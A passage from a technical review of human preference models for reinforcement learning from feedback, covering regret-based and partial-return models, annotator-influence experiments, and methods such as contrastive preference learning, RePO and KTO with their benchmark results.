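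The flexible model shows which parts of the regret formula people used. If the weight on partial return is 1, the regret model requires a weight of 1 on the final state's value and −1 on the starting state's value. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53. People therefore gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to the money it made during the clip, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret model requires. In the car example, such a person would give the second driver only partial credit for escaping from a bad position.

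These results all concern shortfall regret, and Knox and colleagues did not ask participants about their feelings. The study also provides no information about attitudes to risk, because the result of every move of the van was certain. A cautious participant and a daring one who agreed about the dollar amounts would have had no reason to answer differently.

### Policies learned from the comparisons

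Knox and colleagues next hid the dollar amounts from a learning algorithm and had it estimate them from the comparisons, once with each preference model. They calculated the best policy for each estimated reward function and scored that policy using the true rewards. The best possible score is 1, and a van moving at random would score 0. They counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were nearly always slightly better. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often, so its practical advantage in this game was that it needed fewer answers from people.

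Simulated judges gave a similar result. Knox and colleagues created 100 random grids and had each preference model learn from comparisons it had generated itself. With 30 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal performance on 83 grids and the partial-return model did so on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

The regret model is harder to fit, because $V^*$ depends on the rewards that the algorithm is trying to learn. In principle, the algorithm would have to solve the whole task again each time it adjusted its estimate of the rewards. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues solved the task in advance for many random reward functions and kept 70 of the resulting policies. For each policy, they recorded how much of each feature, such as coins or brick road, it would encounter starting from each square. The algorithm could then use a weighted sum to calculate what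 each policy would earn under any new estimate, and it used the highest result as an approximation of $V^*$. This works on a small grid with six features, but choosing a suitable set of policies would be much harder for a robot with cameras.

### Why early endings matter

The partial-return model's good results depended on data that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help it. In the first 1,437 comparisons, both clips in a pair contained the same number of moves before the episode ended. With these comparisons, the partial-return model learned a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999.

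The cause is a constant that the comparisons cannot determine. Suppose the algorithm adds $2 to the reward for every move, so that an ordinary move earns $1 instead of costing $1. The partial return of every three-move clip rises by $6, so the difference between any two clips stays the same and the partial-return model fits the answers exactly as well as before. But the van now earns money by driving, and the best policy is to circle forever without making the delivery.

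In a task with a fixed length, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change how policies rank, because every policy receives it the same number of times. This is why Christiano and colleagues could set the average reward to zero. In a task that can end early, the choice of constant may determine whether the agent tries to finish.

Knox and colleagues solved the problem by adding pairs in which one clip ended sooner. They treated the time after the end as extra steps with a fixed reward of 0. Suppose one van delivers on its first move and another on its third. Under the true rewards, the first earns $50 and the second $48. If $2 is added to every real move, the first earns $52 and the second $54. The two reward functions now predict different answers, so the comparisons can rule one of them out. When they removed only these pairs from the full data, the partial-return model's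 score fell to −12.7 again.

The fix assumes that people place no value on what happens after an episode ends. That assumption would not hold for someone who imagines the van going on to its next delivery.

The regret model doesn't need such pairs because changing the constant changes which moves are best. If driving earned money, moving away from the destination could be better than moving towards it. A consistent preference for the van heading for its destination would contradict that reward function, even if neither van arrives during the clip.

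### The identifiability theorem for regret

Knox and colleagues prove more generally that if people's choices follow the regret model and a researcher has unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, any reward function that best fits these data has the same optimal policies as the true one.

The proof relies on regret being 0 when every action in a segment is optimal and positive otherwise. The segments that no other segment beats are therefore exactly those that contain only optimal actions. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same segments highest, so the same actions must be optimal under it in each state. The proof works whether or not people make random mistakes, and any mistakes they make need not follow the logistic curve.

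The partial-return model fails this test when people never make mistakes, as in the safe-or-gamble task, and when tasks can end at different times, because of the constant. It also fails when segments contain only one step and the discount factor is unknown. A single reward is the same whatever the discount factor, so one-step comparisons cannot show how much weight the agent should give future rewards.

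The guarantee covers only the best behaviour in the environment that the segments came from. Two reward functions can agree on that behaviour and still favour different behaviour in another environment. In the safe-or-gamble task, for instance, gambling is the best choice whether a win is worth 11 or 20, but if the chance of winning falls to 40%, it is the best choice only when a win is worth 20. As in that task, the best actions can be learned from the judges' answers only because the judges already know them.

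### What the regret model assumes about people

The first assumption is that people can recognise good decisions. This is reasonable for a van on a small grid, but less so for a chess position or a medical treatment plan. If annotators wrongly think a chess sacrifice is a blunder, a regret-based learner will search for rewards that make it one.

The regret model also requires people to judge decisions by their quality, not their results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The delivery task could not show which they do, because a good decision in that game never has an unlucky result. Knox and colleagues did test both models on grids where some squares had an even chance of a win or a loss, but they used simulated judges. When a win was worth 1,000 and a loss was worth −50, the regret model produced near-optimal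 policies on all ten grids, and the partial-return model produced them on none. This shows the benefit of having judges who ignore luck, but it doesn't show that people ignore it.

The regret formula also assumes that people are risk-neutral, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are both expected returns. Suppose a road takes 8 moves, while a tunnel is equally likely to leave the van 2 or 12 moves from its destination, an average of 7. A cautious annotator may still prefer the van that stays on the road, and a learner using the regret model would then assign tunnels a hidden penalty greater than one move. This is the same mistake as explaining a driver's caution by an exaggerated penalty for collisions. The regret model therefore lets people express judgements about gambles, but a learner using it will infer the wrong rewards if those judgements aren't risk-neutral.

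### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

Methods based on partial return have worked well, even though people may judge clips by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. It considers a developer who fits the usual partial-return model to comparisons that came from regret.

Both preference models add up a number for each step and put the difference between the two totals into a logistic curve. If the choices came from regret, the number that fits best at each step is not the reward but the optimal advantage,

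$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

An action's advantage is the regret of that single step with its sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. On an open road, a move towards the destination and a move away from it both have a reward of −1, but their advantages are 0 and −2, because the move away wastes one move and requires another to get back.

An agent trained on these numbers as if they were rewards will still learn the right behaviour if the numbers are exact. The best possible total is 0, and the agent reaches it only by taking an optimal action at every step. Training may even be easier, because the agent learns at once whether a move was good instead of waiting for the delivery. In simulations, Knox and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned faster from advantages, including estimated ones, than from the true rewards.

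Errors in the estimates can bring back the problem with the constant. Suppose the fitted numbers are all 1.5 too high, so that a move towards the destination scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. Driving forwards and back then scores 1, and the van can repeat this forever. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted numbers as rewards with choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better method in 73 of them. Including steps after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0, reduced the error in the constant but did not remove it.

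Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding 1.5 to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. It also makes a separate stage of reinforcement learning unnecessary. Contrastive preference learning, a method for training policies directly, builds on this idea.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually collect comparisons of single responses and train the model to make each response score highly, without considering later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a response can affect everything that follows, but an advantage already includes those effects, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations. However, the advantage interpretation works only if annotators consider how the rest of the conversation will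 go, and all the comparisons in this study came from simulated judges.

The difference between rewards and advantages also matters when the environment changes. A new road across the grid would change the best move at many junctions, even though the value of a coin and the penalty for hitting a sheep would stay the same. A developer who had learned the rewards could use them to calculate new routes, but an agent with learned advantages would still rank the old routes higher, because its scores combine what people value with what they believed would happen next.

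### Changing the people instead of the model

If annotators do not behave as a preference model assumes, a developer can look for a better model or try to change how the annotators answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; journal version 2026). Participants again learned the rewards of a delivery game. Some then received help or instructions that encouraged them to compare clips by partial return or by regret, while control groups did not.

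The first experiment tested whether people's comparisons can be influenced at all. Participants saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use the number. Developers could not show these numbers in practice, because they would already need to know the reward to calculate them.

In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They practised on pairs of clips with feedback about which answer was correct, and were warned in the instructions against using the other quantity. In a follow-up, participants had the same lessons but then judged clips from an unfamiliar spaceship game with different rewards.

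The third experiment varied only the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret.

A final follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried to encourage one group to judge paths in a third way, by the change in expected return. This is the simple regret formula with its sign reversed, so a path gets credit for luck if the van takes an unwise tunnel and comes out next to its destination. They asked this group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

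| Intervention | Intended model | People in the group | Choices fitted the model better than the control group's | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Number shown on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Lessons, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Lessons, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Lessons, new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Better |
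| Lessons, new game | Regret | 10 | No clear difference | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | Not significantly | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The judgements in the last column come from comparing graphs of how often each dataset led to near-optimal behaviour, not from statistical tests. Most of the groups were also very small, and in the experiment with new questions, 33 of 60 people failed the checks on understanding and attention. There is good evidence that displays and lessons can change people's answers, but only weak evidence that a new question alone does much.

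People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the policies learned from their answers were worse than those learned from the control group's. This is an exception to the claim in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' conclusion that all the training interventions led to better reward functions. They attribute the worse policies to partial return's identifiability problems. Answers can therefore fit a model better and still be less useful, if the model leaves out information that people would otherwise have provided.

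The lessons about regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Participants taught regret found it harder to concentrate than those taught partial return, and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they had been taught. There was also less room for improvement, because the regret model already fitted the untrained control group's preferences better than the partial return model fitted those of participants taught partial return. This supports the original finding that people naturally judge clips more by regret than by partial return.

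The tunnels let participants treat good decisions and good luck differently. Asking them where they would prefer to start was meant to make luck count, but it moved their answers significantly towards the regret model, which does not include luck. With ten people in each group, this is too little evidence to say how people usually judge a lucky mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not estimate anyone's attitude to risk, and they list risk aversion among the topics they leave aside.

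### Better measurement or a different preference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the delivery game, where everyone learned the same dollar amounts and a lesson in adding them up does not alter them. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is also ambiguous, because one person may answer about the money collected so far and another about where the van is heading. A developer who treats both answers as the same kind of evidence will misunderstand at least one of them. A more specific question reduces this confusion, as careful wording does in a survey.

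The argument is weaker outside the laboratory, where annotators bring their own values and nobody knows the correct rewards. Participants in the second experiment rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. The partial-return group followed its rule anyway, so some of their answers reflected what they had been taught rather than which path they thought was better.

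Lessons of this kind could also erase the preferences a developer should be trying to learn. The cautious annotator prefers the 8-move road to a tunnel that takes 7 moves on average. If a trainer marks that answer wrong, the data will fit the regret model more closely but will no longer reflect the annotator's dislike of risk. The data would also lose the preference of someone who avoided the tunnel because they expected to regret a bad result. An agent trained on the data would take the tunnel, and its score would not show that the person objected.

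Researchers could test whether training the annotators improved the measurement by showing untrained people the finished agents and asking, in neutral words, which they would want to use. If it did, these people should also prefer the agent that learned from trained annotators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored their agents against the dollar amounts they had taught the annotators, so those scores cannot answer this question.

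They also suggest collecting a separate set of answers to each of several questions, instead of fitting one model to all judgements. In their example, answers about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner with both sets has more information than either alone provides, as long as each answer is labelled with the question it addresses.

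## Training policies and language models directly on regret

Knox and colleagues fitted the regret model with a shortcut suited to small grids. Later methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward function, which makes regret practical for robots with cameras and for language models.

### From advantages to probabilities

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. With this bonus, the best policy does not always take the best action. It takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's advantage:

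$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose an agent has two possible moves, one of which is worse by 2 once everything that follows is counted. If $\alpha$ is 1, the best policy chooses the better move 88% of the time and the worse one 12%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, as the advantages do.

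A clip's score is then $\alpha$ times the sum of the log-probabilities the policy assigns to the actions in it. Hejna and colleagues pass the difference between two clips' scores through the usual logistic function and adjust the policy to predict which clip people prefer. Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected ones, without a reward model or a separate reinforcement learning stage.

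This also removes the constant that made the delivery van drive in circles. Adding 1.5 to every log-probability would make the probabilities in each state sum to about 4.5, but a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that if people's answers follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons lead to the best policy for those people's rewards. They also show that direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a special case of their method, where each clip is a single step and both clips start from the same state.

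With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a factor below 1, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

The method leaves no reward function to inspect, so if a cautious annotator always rejected the tunnels, a developer could not tell from the policy whether the annotator disliked tunnels or uncertainty.

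Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The judge was another trained agent, which always completed the task and estimated the regret of each clip. When the robot received direct readings of its surroundings and there were few comparisons, the method did better than a reward-based one on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as the reward-based method and took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5. These results show that the method learns efficiently from a judge that uses regret.

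A smaller test used 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. The method scored 109 on one hopping dataset, against 87 and 89 for two reward-based methods, but 48 on one walking dataset, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the one person who labelled the walking data followed rules set in advance instead of judging by regret. They also trained on labels that another model had extrapolated from the human answers, so the test is weak evidence about how people judge.

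### Recording which policy acted

Contrastive preference learning scores each action as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that recorded behaviour often comes from agents that make mistakes.

Suppose a student can begin a maths problem with a short, clever method or a long, routine one. An expert earns 20 points with the clever method and 10 with the routine one. A beginner also earns 10 with the routine method, but gets stuck on the clever one and earns 5. If we assume perfect play from then on, the clever start has a regret of 0 and the routine start a regret of 10, whoever is working. Cho and colleagues instead define regret as

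$$V^*(s)-Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the behaviour. The beginner's clever start now has a regret of 15, so the routine start is better for the beginner and worse for the expert.

If judges take a policy's skill into account but the dataset does not record which policy produced each clip, their answers will seem to contradict each other. A learner may then attribute differences in skill to chance. Cho and colleagues avoid this by labelling each clip with its policy.

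They tested their method on the same six robot tasks, with four kinds of dataset for each. It had a higher success rate than contrastive preference learning in 22 of the 24 combinations, but beat the reward-based method in only 14. The largest gains came in picking objects out of a bin. With clips from several policies and few comparisons, its success rate on that task was 84%, compared with 18% for contrastive preference learning.

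When nobody knows which policy produced a clip, Cho and colleagues assume it came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This assumption made little difference to performance when all the clips came from policies of similar skill, but performance dropped substantially when skill varied. As in Hejna and colleagues' main tests, the labels came from a trained agent's estimates of regret.

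### Imagined continuations and missed alternatives

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to language models and call their method regret-based preference optimisation (RePO). They argue that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, so the first half of a solution can seem promising or hopeless before it has received any reward.

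They also argue that people compare what happened with what could have happened. In their example, people may prefer a decision that earned less but would usually have turned out well over one that earned more but could easily have gone badly.

Kim and colleagues cite psychological research that supports the general claim that people use mental simulation and counterfactual thinking, but it does not show that annotators do so when they compare chatbot responses. Caution could also explain the example, since a cautious person might reject the decision that could have gone badly even if its average result was better. Like the earlier regret model, RePO cannot represent that caution, and its "regret" is shortfall regret.

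### RePO's two-part formula

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, $q$, and the action is the next piece of text, $o$. If $\mu$ is the source policy, meaning the model that wrote the response, the regret splits into two parts:

$$V^*(q)-Q^{\mu}(q,o)=\big[V^*(q)-Q^*(q,o)\big]+\big[Q^*(q,o)-Q^{\mu}(q,o)\big].$$

The first bracket is what this step costs if the best policy writes the rest. The second is the further cost of having the source model write it. Kim and colleagues prove that both can be calculated from probabilities alone:

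$$\text{regret}=-\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}+\alpha\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before training, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ adds up how much the source model's choices differ from the best policy's over the rest of the response. The first term is DPO's score with its sign reversed.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and the source model gives the correct next step a probability of 50% while the best policy gives it 80%. The first term is −0.47 for the correct step and 0.92 for the only alternative. Regret can be negative here because the benchmark is an average over the best policy's choices, and some choices are better than that average. If one more step remains, and the source model gets it right 60% of the time and the best policy 90% of the time, the second term is 0.31. The correct step then has a total regret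 of −0.16.

Calculating the second term exactly would require many continuations from every point in the response. Kim and colleagues use the rest of the recorded response as a single continuation, and the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, stands in for the best policy. For a response of $T$ tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model produces), the estimate at token $t$ is

$$-\alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)}+\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{t+l})}{\mu(o_{t+l})}\right),$$

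where each probability depends on the text before that token. One continuation gives a noisy estimate. In the example, the second term comes out as −0.41 if the recorded step was correct and 1.39 if it was wrong, although the true value is 0.31.

If the source model is unknown, a version called RePO_det sets $\mu$ to 1 for every recorded token, as if the source could have written nothing else. The $\log \mu$ term then drops out of the formula. When $\mu$ is known, its recorded values stay fixed during training, so in this estimate they affect only how strongly each pair of responses influences the policy.

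The estimate also gives later tokens more weight. Each token's log-probability counts once in its own term and again, as part of an average, in the term of every earlier token. In a response of 100 tokens, the last token has about six times the weight of the first. The last tokens of a maths solution usually contain the answer, so RePO could improve maths scores simply by emphasising answers. Training with DPO using the same token weights would test this.

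### Results against DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

For the tests on general questions, Kim and colleagues had four Qwen models answer each of about 16,000 prompts. GPT-5-mini scored the answers. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, chosen at random. They then trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on these pairs.

RePO's closest competitor was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), whose training loss borrows from prospect theory. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers, the 1.7B model won 43.7% of comparisons when trained with RePO, 38.9% with KTO and 25.8% with DPO. After correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the win rates were 36.6% for RePO, 34.7% for KTO and 23.9% for DPO. The 4B model trained with RePO had an uncorrected win rate of 60.1%, at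 least four points above KTO's. KTO did better on Arena-Hard, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

For mathematics, Kim and colleagues generated solutions to problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets and formed more than 60,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution.

| Test | RePO, 1.7B | KTO, 1.7B | RePO, 4B | KTO, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 27.1 | 30.4 | 60.1 | 63.9 |
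| GSM8K | 80.5 | 79.7 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| MATH | 54.5 | 54.4 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| MATH500 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 66.2 | 67.6 |
| AMC23 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| Minerva | 20.6 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 25.7 |

RePO was ahead on four of the five maths tests with the 1.7B model, while KTO was ahead on all five with the 4B model. The AMC23 scores are the least reliable, since the test has only 40 questions. Kim and colleagues also generated five sets of randomly sampled answers, and KTO's average was again higher on all five tests with the 4B model, and on three of the five with the 1.7B model.

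The comparison with DPO on mathematics is uneven because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det. They ended up with a learning rate ten times the one they used for the other methods. KTO's lead with the 4B model is more impressive because KTO had no such tuning.

RePO_det can also learn from a source model that uses a different tokenizer. After training on solutions from a Qwen model, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2 on GSM8K with RePO_det and 61.6 with KTO. The instruction-tuned version of Llama improved from 42.2 to 46.5 on MATH but fell from 82.0 to 80.4 on GSM8K.

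Kim and colleagues suggest that people tend to judge unfinished work harshly, and a further experiment tested whether RePO already includes this tendency. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added training pairs in which the full solution was preferred to the shortened one. With the 1.7B model, the extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6 to 77.7, while RePO's stayed at about 80. But the main results give ordinary DPO a score of 77.3 on the same test, and measured from that baseline, DPO's gain would be only 0.4 points. RePO's extra weight on late tokens could also explain why the added pairs did not raise its score.

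### An experiment with people

In a poster for the paper, Kim and colleagues write that modelling preferences as regret "aligns better with human judgment" than reward maximisation. Their benchmarks cannot establish this, because GPT-5-mini or an answer checker supplied every training label, and models or answer checkers also evaluated the results.

Replacing GPT-5-mini with human annotators would not be enough, because the comparisons cannot distinguish regret from partial return. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt and run to the end, and adding a given text to a prompt always produces the same result. Under these conditions, Knox and colleagues' regret model and partial return predict the same answers. RePO's definition also depends on the source model, but GPT-5-mini's instructions did not identify which model wrote each response.

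A better experiment would teach people the rewards, as in the delivery task, and ask them to compare unfinished attempts. Participants could see the clever and routine starts to the maths problem and be told whether an expert or a beginner was working. If neither start has earned any points yet, partial return predicts no preference. Regret that assumes perfect play afterwards predicts a preference for the clever start in both cases. Cho and colleagues' definition, which RePO adopts, predicts a preference for the clever start when the expert is working and the routine one when the beginner is. Participants could also say how they expect each attempt to end, which would show whether their choices match those expectations.

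Testing whether missed alternatives affect people's preferences requires attempts that start from different positions. Suppose two people earn the same points and reach equally good positions, but one passed up a quick solution. Partial return predicts no preference between them, while regret predicts that people will favour the one who missed nothing. The effect should be larger when researchers point out the quick solution. Some attempts should also carry a stated chance of failure so that researchers can measure caution separately.

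A separate experiment could test whether RePO trains better assistants, which it might do even if the first experiment showed that people do not judge by regret. Researchers could train models with RePO, KTO and DPO on the same human comparisons, run the same hyperparameter search for each method, and include a version of DPO with extra weight on late tokens. New participants would then choose between the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

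## Kahneman–Tversky Optimization of language models

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked as good or bad, rather than from pairs of answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived it from prospect theory's value function, aiming to maximise how much people value a model's answers instead of predicting which of two answers they prefer. KTO beat RePO on some benchmarks and lost to it on others. The method often works well, but it is much less clear that its formula describes anyone's attitude to gains, losses or risk.

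### How the loss works

KTO has no separate reward model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before training and $\pi_\theta$ is the current version, the implied reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

An answer's reward is the natural log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. This is 0 at the start of training. An answer that has become 20 times as likely has a reward of 3.0, and one that has become half as likely has a reward of −0.7. The definition comes from the usual training objective, which includes a penalty of size $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r^*/\beta}$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, and then rescales the results to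 sum to 1. Under that policy, the log-ratio is the true reward divided by $\beta$, minus an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

Prospect theory also needs a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything else the model might have written, so they use the average implied reward of the model's own answers:

$$z_0=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

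The reference point, $z_0$, is the model's divergence from its starting version. An answer counts as a gain if its reward is above $z_0$ and as a loss if it is below.

Tversky and Kahneman's power function made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, which also flattens out for large gains and large losses. The value of an answer is

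$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ minus this value, averaged over the data. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of good and bad answers, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens.

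Suppose both weights are 1 and, for simplicity, so is $\beta$ (its default is 0.1). Before training, every reward is 0, so a good answer and a bad one each have a loss of 0.5. After some training, the good answer is 20 times as likely as before, the bad one is half as likely, and $z_0$ is 1. The good answer's reward is now 2.0 above the reference point, which gives a loss of 0.12. The bad answer's reward is 1.7 below it, which gives a loss of 0.16. If training had changed all the model's answers so much that $z_0$ rose to 3, the good answer's loss would still be 0.5 at the same reward.

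Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require many new answers from the model at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and use 0 if the average is negative. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but point out that people's reference points would be too, because people give too much weight to answers they have judged recently. They did not check whether the two biases are similar.

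### Human-aware losses

KTO belongs to a larger family that Ethayarajh and colleagues call human-aware losses. A loss is in the family if one can write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a\,v\big(r-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\big)\Big]+C,$$

where $r$ is the implied reward, possibly rescaled, $Q$ is the distribution of answers that supplies the reference point, $v$ is a function that never decreases, $a$ is a positive or negative weight for each example, and $C$ is a constant.

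*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that DPO and PPO-Clip are both human-aware losses. DPO's reference point is the reward of the rejected answer, and its value function is $\log\sigma$. PPO-Clip is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each token's probability with its probability under an earlier version of the model. For a token with a positive advantage, the value is the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap that is often 1.2. The proof gets a reference point of 0 by mixing the old and new versions of the model in whatever proportion makes the average reward 0. This mixture satisfies the definition, but it is not a plausible description of what people compare answers with.

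The value functions differ in how they treat a gain and a loss of the same size. The table shows the change in value when the reward moves one unit above or below the reference point, with $\beta$ and the weights at 1:

| Value function | Gain of 1 | Loss of 1 | Loss relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | +1.00 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| DPO | +0.38 | −0.62 | 1.6 |
| PPO-Clip, positive advantage | +0.20 | −0.63 | 3.2 |
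| KTO | +0.23 | −0.23 | 1.0 |

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) is the only loss discussed here without loss aversion. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which builds a version of KTO for pairwise comparisons, attributes loss aversion in the original to the flattening of its logistic curve, but a logistic curve flattens equally on both sides of the reference point.

The definition of a human-aware loss requires neither loss aversion nor any particular curvature, so a straight line qualifies. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, and do not claim that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour. They compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that don't meet the definition. The human-aware losses did as well or better at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant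 only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Because the comparison included only two methods of each kind, many other differences between them could explain the result.

### The 2024 results

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets, splitting each pair of answers into a good one and a bad one. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with answers from the datasets. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

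KTO also worked with very uneven data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed the same model trained with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

The best-known result comes from Zephyr, a model based on Mistral 7B, which they trained on a dataset of AI-generated feedback called UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, KTO scored 13.5 points more than DPO. They then changed one part of the loss at a time and also measured performance on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

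| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, only one answer from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, value function $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by about four points on each test, so most of its lead over DPO did not depend on the reference point. Changing the curve to DPO's $\log\sigma$ had a larger effect, removing nearly all of the lead on GSM8K and all of it on BBH.

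The straight line is the risk-neutral version, and its collapse on BBH is weaker evidence for prospect theory than it appears. The same model won 10.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 7.8% for the DPO model, and scored about the same as the model before preference training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so it had not lost its abilities across the board. BBH counts only exact matches, so part of the collapse may reflect the form of the answers. A straight-line loss also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making bad answers ever less likely. This could damage a model whether or not its users are risk-neutral.

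In one experiment, human annotators compared answers from Mistral 7B models with answers from a dataset, making 214 comparisons for each method. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's answer 62.1% of the time. This is good evidence that KTO can produce more useful answers, but the annotators made no choices about risk.

### Use and comparisons in 2025 and 2026

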